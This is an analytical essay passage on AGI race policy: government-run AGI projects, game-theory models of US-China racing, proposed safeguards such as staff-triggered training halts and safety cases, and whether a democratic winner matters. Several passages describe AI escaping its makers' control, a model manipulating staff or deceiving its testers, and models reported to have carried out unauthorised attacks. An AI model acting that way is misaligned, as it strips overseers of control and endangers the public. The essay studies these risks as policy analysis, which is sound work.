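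Competition between companies is a check on recklessness, though an imperfect one. A researcher who thinks one laboratory has become reckless can leave for another and tell the public why. In a single classified project, the same researcher would have no rival to join and might go to prison for speaking publicly.

Some of the people who would lose their companies have spoken favourably of a government project. Futurism reported in 2026 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. His remark is an admission that private control needs defending, but it is weak evidence that state control would work, since he gave no design for such a project. The journalist Casey Newton, whom Futurism quotes, thought that Altman did not want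 the government to nationalise the AI companies, at least for now.

### Could one project slow down?

The most attractive part of the case is the safety argument, in which a national project is a way to stop development rather than speed it up. Aschenbrenner expects a period in which measurements of a new model's behaviour look ambiguous and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run. A company that waits three months may be overtaken by a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under Anthropic's safety policy in 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. A single project could set one safety threshold for everybody.

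By a rough calculation, merging the American laboratories into one project could allow a much longer pause in development. Suppose that the leading American laboratory is one month ahead of the next, and that the Pentagon's technology chief is right to put the United States six to twelve months ahead of China. The leading laboratory could pause for a month on its own before an American competitor caught up, whereas the merged project could pause for at least six months before China did. Aschenbrenner thinks safety might require a delay of about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

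But a law could make all the laboratories pause together without merging them. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed every week, and that the decisions would resemble those of a war. He concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent either. The country also does not need a national project to have a lead. The commission's 2026 report found that China still had far less computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

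Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, rejects such a project entirely. The day after the commission published its report, he called an AGI race a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He argues that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly, and that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system. A race leaves no time to find out how, and gives each side reasons to hand more and more decisions to the machine. The winning country would end up with an AI that ran its nuclear and financial systems and did not obey it. Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that strengthen industry, medicine and defence without general intelligence.

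Tegmark overstates the agreement among scientists. Hastings-Woodhouse, who also fears loss of control, finds little consensus about how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. But Tegmark's argument does not require certainty, because even a one-in-ten chance of losing control would make "we must get there first" a poor summary of the national interest. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger, he said that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His reply does not address Tegmark's fear that neither government would control the system.

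His objection applies to private races as well as public ones, so it does not show that companies should keep the work. It is strongest against the commission's version, which is explicitly a programme for racing. Aschenbrenner at least wants a lead so that some of it can be used for safety work.

A merged project could also create a single point of failure. If one laboratory among several misreads a warning sign, the others may notice, because they use different methods and have an interest in finding fault. The leaders of a merged project might settle on one way of testing whether a model was deceiving them, and if the test was wrong, no American competitor would be left to show it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for separate lines of safety research, which would help, but the teams would still answer to the same leaders and work to the same deadline.

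### How the forecast stands

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. He expected that around 2026 or 2027, people in Washington would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He also expected the core research team of a few hundred people to have moved to a secure location by "late 26/27/28".

As of December 2026, that has not happened. The researchers still work for competing companies, which still sell their models to the public. The forecast has not failed, because the forecast period has only just begun and runs to the end of 2028. But some of the events he expected to set off the project have occurred and led to a milder response. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would convince officials. Models have since carried out unauthorised attacks, and the government has responded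 with checks before release and a voluntary safety accord. This is modest evidence against his view that a government project is inevitable. It would be stronger evidence if he had not also allowed for a loose joint venture that was "functionally" a state project, a description that a defender could stretch to cover many kinds of contracts and vetting. The predicted move to a secure site is the part of the forecast that people will be able to check.

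In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched a large government AI programme called the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science on them, and use those models to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It does not make AGI a goal or merge any companies. It also provides no new money, because only Congress can appropriate funds, so the work depends on what Congress provides. Supporters of the commission's AGI project would still have to persuade Congress to pay for it.

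### Safeguards for a centralised project

If a government took over AGI development, much would depend on the project's internal rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such rules without taking a position on whether a government should take over.

The project would have to collect evidence from the beginning on whether it was learning to control its systems as fast as it was making them more capable, so that giving up the goal of building AGI quickly remained a real option. A separate team at one of the national laboratories would develop ways to verify an international agreement, such as chips that block forbidden computations. Without such tools, a president who wanted to stop could not check that China had stopped too.

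In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord. The employee would contact one designated person, whose only task was to carry out the halt, and who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same designated person, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks and so no remote switch.

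The board would also control routine work. Before the project could train a model, use it internally or give it wider access to computers and data, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board, technical experts to sit on it as full members, and Congress to make its decisions binding. The nearest existing body, which oversees safety at the nuclear weapons plants, can require the Department of Energy to respond to its advice but not to follow it.

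Another office would track foreign progress and prepare for diplomacy. It would write detailed plans for crises, including a nuclear power's threat to attack the project, the theft of a model's weights, and evidence that China was about to reach AGI first. If the United States paused because it had discovered a grave danger, the plan would be to tell China, offer evidence that China could verify, and begin talks on a treaty. The office would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

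Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that a project that followed these rules would have to delay AGI until somebody learned how.

### Could a military command keep to them?

A military command could probably manage the emergency stop, since armed forces already rehearse for rare disasters. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the project's alarms on a military method, the system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Letting a junior engineer overrule a commander for an hour would be unusual in a military organisation, but a written procedure and regular drills could make it normal.

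A long pause would be much harder. The officer in charge would be responsible for beating China, and each month of delay would look like failure. If Congress set up a programme "dedicated to racing to" AGI, in the commission's words, its commander could also reasonably say that stopping was against orders. Because the work would be secret, most outsiders couldn't challenge a decision to continue. Explaining a pause to China would also require officers to tell a rival something about their most secret programme.

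Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the office monitoring foreign progress could be part of the Department of Defense. That would be reasonable if another department ran the project. If the Pentagon ran it, it would be both building AGI and judging how close China was, and the separation that the safeguard depends on would be mainly formal.

Civilian managers would face many of the same pressures as military ones, and a president determined to win could pressure either. The outcome would depend on who had the authority to say no. A safeguard that existed only as department policy would last only as long as the secretary wanted it to. A military command probably would not give up the goal on its own, but it might keep to a pause it disliked if it answered to a civilian board with powers fixed in law, because armed forces under civilian control are used to carrying out decisions they would not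 have made.

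## What models of an arms race predict

Whether a military or civilian project could pause without falling behind would depend heavily on its rivals. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their models predict that competition tempts everyone to give up safety, but they differ on whether states are trapped in a race or could leave it if they trusted each other.

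### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, which represents factors such as talent and computing power, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

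Three numbers describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the spread of capability. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and when it is small, a team can easily overtake by cutting corners.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

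Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

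s = μ/(ne)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, the safety level is a half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it falls to zero. The danger depends on the number of teams, n, multiplied by e, so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

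Real competitors seem to behave somewhat like this. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a one-in-five chance of ending each time. In this experiment, falling behind drove players to the unsafe option. But players in an experiment have little to lose, and a government might be more careful.

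### Why knowing more can raise the danger

One would expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew where they stood. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Spread and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
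| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival just behind gives up nearly all its precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, for example, the leader's safety level is only 0.1.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the condition of complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is no longer true, because companies publish test results for their models and anyone can compare them.

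*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether secrecy or openness about rivals' capabilities is more dangerous. It changes the model so that the team with the best score usually wins but can lose through bad luck. A race is "decisive" if a small lead makes victory almost certain. In most of the results, more decisive races are more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, mainly because a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying to catch up.

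Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

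For AGI, their result suggests that openness is most useful early on, when nobody is sure what will work. Near the end, when both sides can see the remaining steps, news that the rival is close could be the most dangerous information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a state that is behind will usually wait until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided the two sides are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable.

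### The Manhattan Trap

Unlike states, the teams in these models cannot attack each other, though they can cause an accident. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence by granting its two assumptions. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that either assumption is true, only that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

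On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the system was finished. It might hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid a Chinese attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but construction, electricity use and supply chains would reveal a project of that size. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Chinese spies might also steal the work and erase the American lead, but if they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

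This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build up a lead and use part of it to work on safety. A larger and more secure lead would frighten China more. But the claim that fear would lead China to attack is the least certain part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. A government facing both dangers might prefer to spy, negotiate or speed up its own work.

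The argument about loss of control is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing how much risk Beijing would take. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also destroy the state that built it, if it stopped obeying. Such a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, since slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene before the lead became decisive. Control would be hardest during fast improvement, because a method that worked on one model might fail on a far more capable successor, and engineers would have little time to find another. A race would also pull researchers and computers away from work on control.

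People who think superintelligence would decide wars should expect a higher risk of losing control of AI than people who expect gradual progress, but might still choose to race. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Katzke and Futerman add that even a system its makers could control might give them enough power to end democracy at home.

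### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people accept that a race to build AGI would be dangerous but think it is unavoidable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual reasoning that we would like to stop, but our rivals will build AGI if we don't. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

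Katzke and Futerman think that the race is a trust dilemma instead. They give each result a score, where only the order is meant to be taken seriously:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

(Their printed table swaps the two unequal results, which would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that raced. Their text requires the order shown here.)

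The United States does best by matching China's choice. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing alone would be worth more than 10, and each side would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

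In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the United States would still want to race even if inspectors proved that China had stopped, so an agreement would also need punishments. In a trust dilemma, inspectors only have to make each side confident enough that the other will restrain itself. If q is the chance that China restrains itself, restraint is worth 10q to the United States, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is better when q is greater than 1/9, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect.

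That threshold depends heavily on the scores, and another of their examples implies a much higher one. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence would end in loss of control. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its survival would build. It would abstain only if inspections brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent, making it more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. Inspections might achieve that if they were very good.

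Researchers at RAND worked out where the line between the two games lies. In the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present, a country can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance x of coming first, which is below a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

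(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. For instance, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared harm from acceleration is worse than 16, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. Whatever the harm, each still accelerates if it expects the other to.

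When the countries choose repeatedly, they can also punish cheating by agreeing that if one accelerates, the other will accelerate from then on. This works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and normal development brings good returns in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because there may be no later round in which to carry it out, which is a reason to seek an agreement early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models repeated choices and finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology.

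In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whether states race depends partly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one case, two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the model's formulas, both will race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. If uncertainty about the technology doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

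Human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, so restraint looks fairly easy in the model. But governments act on the harm they perceive, and a leader who thinks that talk of extinction is hype will put it near zero. The model also includes a bad case that Katzke and Futerman's table leaves out. If one state is clearly ahead, it may do best to pause while the state behind does best to race, because the pause gives the second state a chance to overtake. The United States thinks it is ahead of China, so China might not pause even if the United States did.

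### Could inspectors tell?

Inspections tend to fail when they reveal too much. A state may refuse to let foreigners check for one forbidden weapon because they would see its other weapons too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is an especially bad case because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. Because nobody would be using superintelligence yet, inspecting the project would expose little of the ordinary economy. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how their owners use them could provide more evidence.

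The weak point is the claim that a superintelligence project could be distinguished from other work. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell frontier models to the public, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from the development of next year's product. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. An agreement that limited all very large training runs would be easier to check than one that banned superintelligence specifically, but it would also cost the companies more.

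### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that developing AGI quickly could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. They may assume the worst and strike. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to make such a mistake. Once AGI exists, it could help leaders predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and so avoid wars that neither side wants.

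Her argument relies on openness as much as speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each is using. A race gives them reasons to hide this information, and she admits that a state may lose out if it discloses its progress and its rival does not. Even if both states were open, Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that openness could make a close, decisive race more dangerous.

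Kreps also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long. If AGI is only a few years away, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anybody speeds up, so there is less to gain from hurrying. Her argument for letting rivals see more of each other's work still holds, but governments could do that while slowing down.

### If nuclear deterrence survives

James Fearon challenges the assumption that underlies both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's prediction of war. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy every enemy weapon or provide a perfect defence. A country facing a flawless missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities or send underwater drones into enemy ports, and the defender would have to stop every one.

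He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and they would still do so if AGI made the United States vastly richer.

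If Fearon is right, coming second would be less disastrous, and states would have less reason to race or to attack a rival's laboratory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when states are evenly matched and technical uncertainty is low, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the lower threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8, so states would begin to prefer a mutual pause at half the perceived harm from a catastrophe.

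However, deterrence might survive in an ugly form, with states that feared for their weapons building more of them, hiding them in stranger places and perhaps loosening control over their use. Leaders might also still act on mistaken fears, as Karl Mueller warns. Nuclear deterrence does nothing about loss of control over AI, because it works by threatening cities, and an AI system that had escaped its makers might have none. Fearon takes no position on that danger. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological weapons, which the United States and China would both want to prevent.

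### Where the models stop

All these models treat each competitor as a single rational decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development and can always speed it up by taking resources away from safety. In the United States, several companies make most of those decisions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president may also be playing a separate game against the opposing party, with an election every four years. A short-term lead over China could help a president win that election even if a mutual pause would be better for the country.

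Most of the models also end when the first team succeeds, as Armstrong and colleagues' does. But a state that came second would probably continue, and its system could cause a disaster too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, both sides took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own caution while the other side's carelessness could still ruin the result. The simplest games have both sides choose at the same time, but in practice each watches the other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

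The models do not include whether soldiers or civilians run a project, so military control could affect the predicted risk only by changing the inputs. It might lower the risk by reducing the number of competitors, but raise it by increasing the enmity between them. Suppose that six companies, divided between the United States and China, compete with an enmity of 0.3 and a μ of 1. If nobody knows anyone's capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 44 per cent chance of disaster. Merging the companies into two national projects would reduce that to zero if the enmity stayed the same. If putting armed forces in charge raised the enmity to 1, the chance would be 50 per cent, slightly higher than before the merger. Neither the formula nor any of the later models predicts whether officers would be more hostile to a foreign rival than the executives or politicians they replaced.

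## Whether it matters if a democracy or an authoritarian state gets there first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race becomes more dangerous the more each team minds losing. Many Americans would mind losing to China far more than losing to Britain, mainly because of how China is governed. If only an authoritarian victory would be a catastrophe, the claim that AGI would be dangerous "whichever nation led" is at best half true.

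### The case for a democratic winner

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, until even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Max Tegmark quotes the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and attacks it as another suicide race.

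Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to advance democracy and peace in the way he expects it to advance health (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Democracies would have to secure that outcome themselves.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) explains more clearly why an authoritarian winner would be worse than earlier dictatorships. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei argues that a dictator with powerful AI would no longer depend on people willing to carry out orders. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a surveillance system could read all the country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government. A chatbot that had talked with someone for years could gradually change their beliefs. People without powerful AI of their own would have little chance of overthrowing such a state, so its repression could become permanent.

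Democracies have institutions that make this harder. A newspaper can reveal a surveillance programme, a judge can order the government to stop it, and voters can remove the politicians who started it. The Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable court, press or election. Even Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, think a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy.

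*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a hostile reply in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. It also points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. The reply is right that repression at home and conquest abroad are separate dangers. A country's form of government is a much better guide to repression than to conquest, since democracies have started plenty of wars. But the permanent repression of 1.4 billion people would be a disaster even if China never attacked anyone.

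An American lead would not by itself prevent that disaster. Amodei worries that several powers with similar AI might divide the world into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each unable to conquer the others but able to repress its own people. The coalition would have to pressure or undermine a nuclear-armed government to free the people inside such a bloc. Corr hopes that AI could defeat Chinese censorship and let Chinese citizens learn about democracy and build a movement for it. The party would probably see this as an attempt to overthrow it, which would give it another reason to race.

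### What American officials mean by winning

US leaders also talk about winning in AI, but they leave out most of Amodei's conditions. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, President Trump called in July 2025 for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Earlier that year, Vice President Vance said in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

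None of these statements defines winning. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt largely with energy, data centres, chip factories and lighter regulation. It called for research on controlling AI, but according to TIME it mentioned neither AGI nor the loss of control of superhuman systems. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, said most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. A government can want its companies to lead the AI market without trying to reach AGI first.

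AI companies have used the contest between democracy and autocracy to argue for particular policies. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, urged the White House to cut regulation so that American AI "built on democratic principles" would prevail over China's. In a May 2026 paper about two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to end sales of chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China. Each policy would also help the company that asked for it, which is a good reason to check what the companies say about China, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

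Lehane's request also weakens the case for a democratic winner. Regulation is one of the main ways elected politicians control a company, so a country that removes it to beat an autocracy gives up part of what was supposed to make its own victory safer. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win, because the point of winning was to have AI that "works for us rather than against us".

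### Which dangers depend on the winner

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of AI. Two of the three, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already made a longer list in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). It covers five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Neither paper sorts the dangers by type of government, but their arguments suggest roughly this division:

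| Danger | How it would happen | Does the winner's government matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | A rival gets AGI first and dominates the loser | A great deal |
| Misuse | The people who control an obedient AGI use it to seize or keep power | A great deal, though no government is immune |
| War | A state that fears defeat attacks before its rival succeeds | Somewhat |
| Loss of control | AGI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend | Little, if every side is hurrying |
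| Accumulated damage | One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses | Somewhat |
| Gradual loss of power | People hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors | Little |

If engineers learned to make AGI do exactly what its users intended, that would remove only the danger of a system with the wrong goals. It might make misuse worse, since a dictator would much prefer an AGI that obeyed.

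The danger of being overtaken is the main reason people give for racing, but racing doesn't guarantee an American victory. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win. If American racing led China to try harder, it could bring about the authoritarian victory it was meant to prevent.

Whether war breaks out depends more on what each side fears than on whether it is a democracy. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of what a model can do are often wrong, so two governments might each enter a war expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Rendall and colleagues also fear that a race would encourage states to hand nuclear decisions to AI. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate parts of a nuclear launch, and they think a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. A democracy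 in that position could be tempted too.

They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop its rival. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. An attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. The winner's form of government matters here mainly because it affects what rivals expect the winner to do with its power. American allies would fear an American AGI less than China would, and a promise of "robust military superiority" would do little to reassure China.

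Loss of control is the danger that depends least on which country builds AGI first, because democratic government does not by itself make a system with unintended goals safe. A democracy might still be more careful, because its journalists and courts could expose a reckless laboratory, whereas officials in an autocracy might hide bad news from their superiors. The records of Soviet and American nuclear plants are relevant evidence. However, an autocracy might find it easier to order every laboratory to stop.

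A race would weaken the democratic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that laws, public debate and cultural change take time, and faster AI development can't speed them up much. A race also encourages secrecy, which leaves the public with less information to debate. If the United States raced by keeping its most advanced models secret and postponing legislation, its laboratories would work under conditions more like those in China.

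States that deeply distrust each other have sometimes treated a danger like this as shared. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share methods of controlling AI, because no country gains if its rival loses control. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI easier to control could also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

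### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman think American democracy might not survive even if the United States won the race and its AI followed instructions. If superintelligence could defeat China's army, as supporters of a race assume, the people who controlled it could also overpower other Americans. Those in control might be the heads of a company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a handful of people.

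Soldiers can refuse an illegal order. For an AI to do the same, its developers would have to train it to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. They would also have to decide whose interpretation of the constitution it should follow when the president and the courts disagree. Katzke and Futerman think this requires political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering. A hurried project would have little time for this, and a secret one would exclude the public, even though the constitution belongs to them. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any design would be enough, because a republic works by limiting every power within it and they can't see what would limit a superintelligence.

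Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies as the fourth. He fears that democratic leaders, too, would no longer need many people's cooperation, and says some democracies are already losing their safeguards against abuse. He gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places, which he thinks would probably not violate the US constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe all of them and work out how loyal most citizens were.

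His answer is to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, perhaps overseen by branches of government other than the executive, so that one or two people could not operate a drone army alone. These limits are sensible, but a race would put pressure on them. If China gained an advantage from something the rule forbade, American officers would soon ask for an exception.

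Katzke and Futerman conclude that democracy would be unlikely to survive even if a democratic state won the race. Their argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because it assumes that a small group would control a single system with no equal. If several companies and agencies had similar systems, they could oppose any group that used one to try to seize power. This adds to the case against merging the laboratories, unless outsiders get real power over the merged project before its AI becomes too strong to resist.

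A would-be dictator in the United States would have to take power illegally or dismantle the existing checks. The Chinese Communist Party already holds power without such checks and would only have to make its hold permanent. Lasting dictatorship is therefore more likely if China develops AGI first than if the United States does, although it might be equally bad in either case.

### Whether China is racing

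The case for an American race depends heavily on what China is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores for the possible outcomes show why. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it also gets 3, because they doubt that it would gain lasting dominance, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. On these numbers, racing is never the worse choice, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The case for restraint therefore needs further support, such as evidence that restraint would make China less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would, because an American race would convince Chinese leaders that they needed to race too.

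China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, found in February 2026 that Chinese policy documents rarely referred to AGI, and that it had not come up at a Politburo study session led by Xi Jinping in April 2025.
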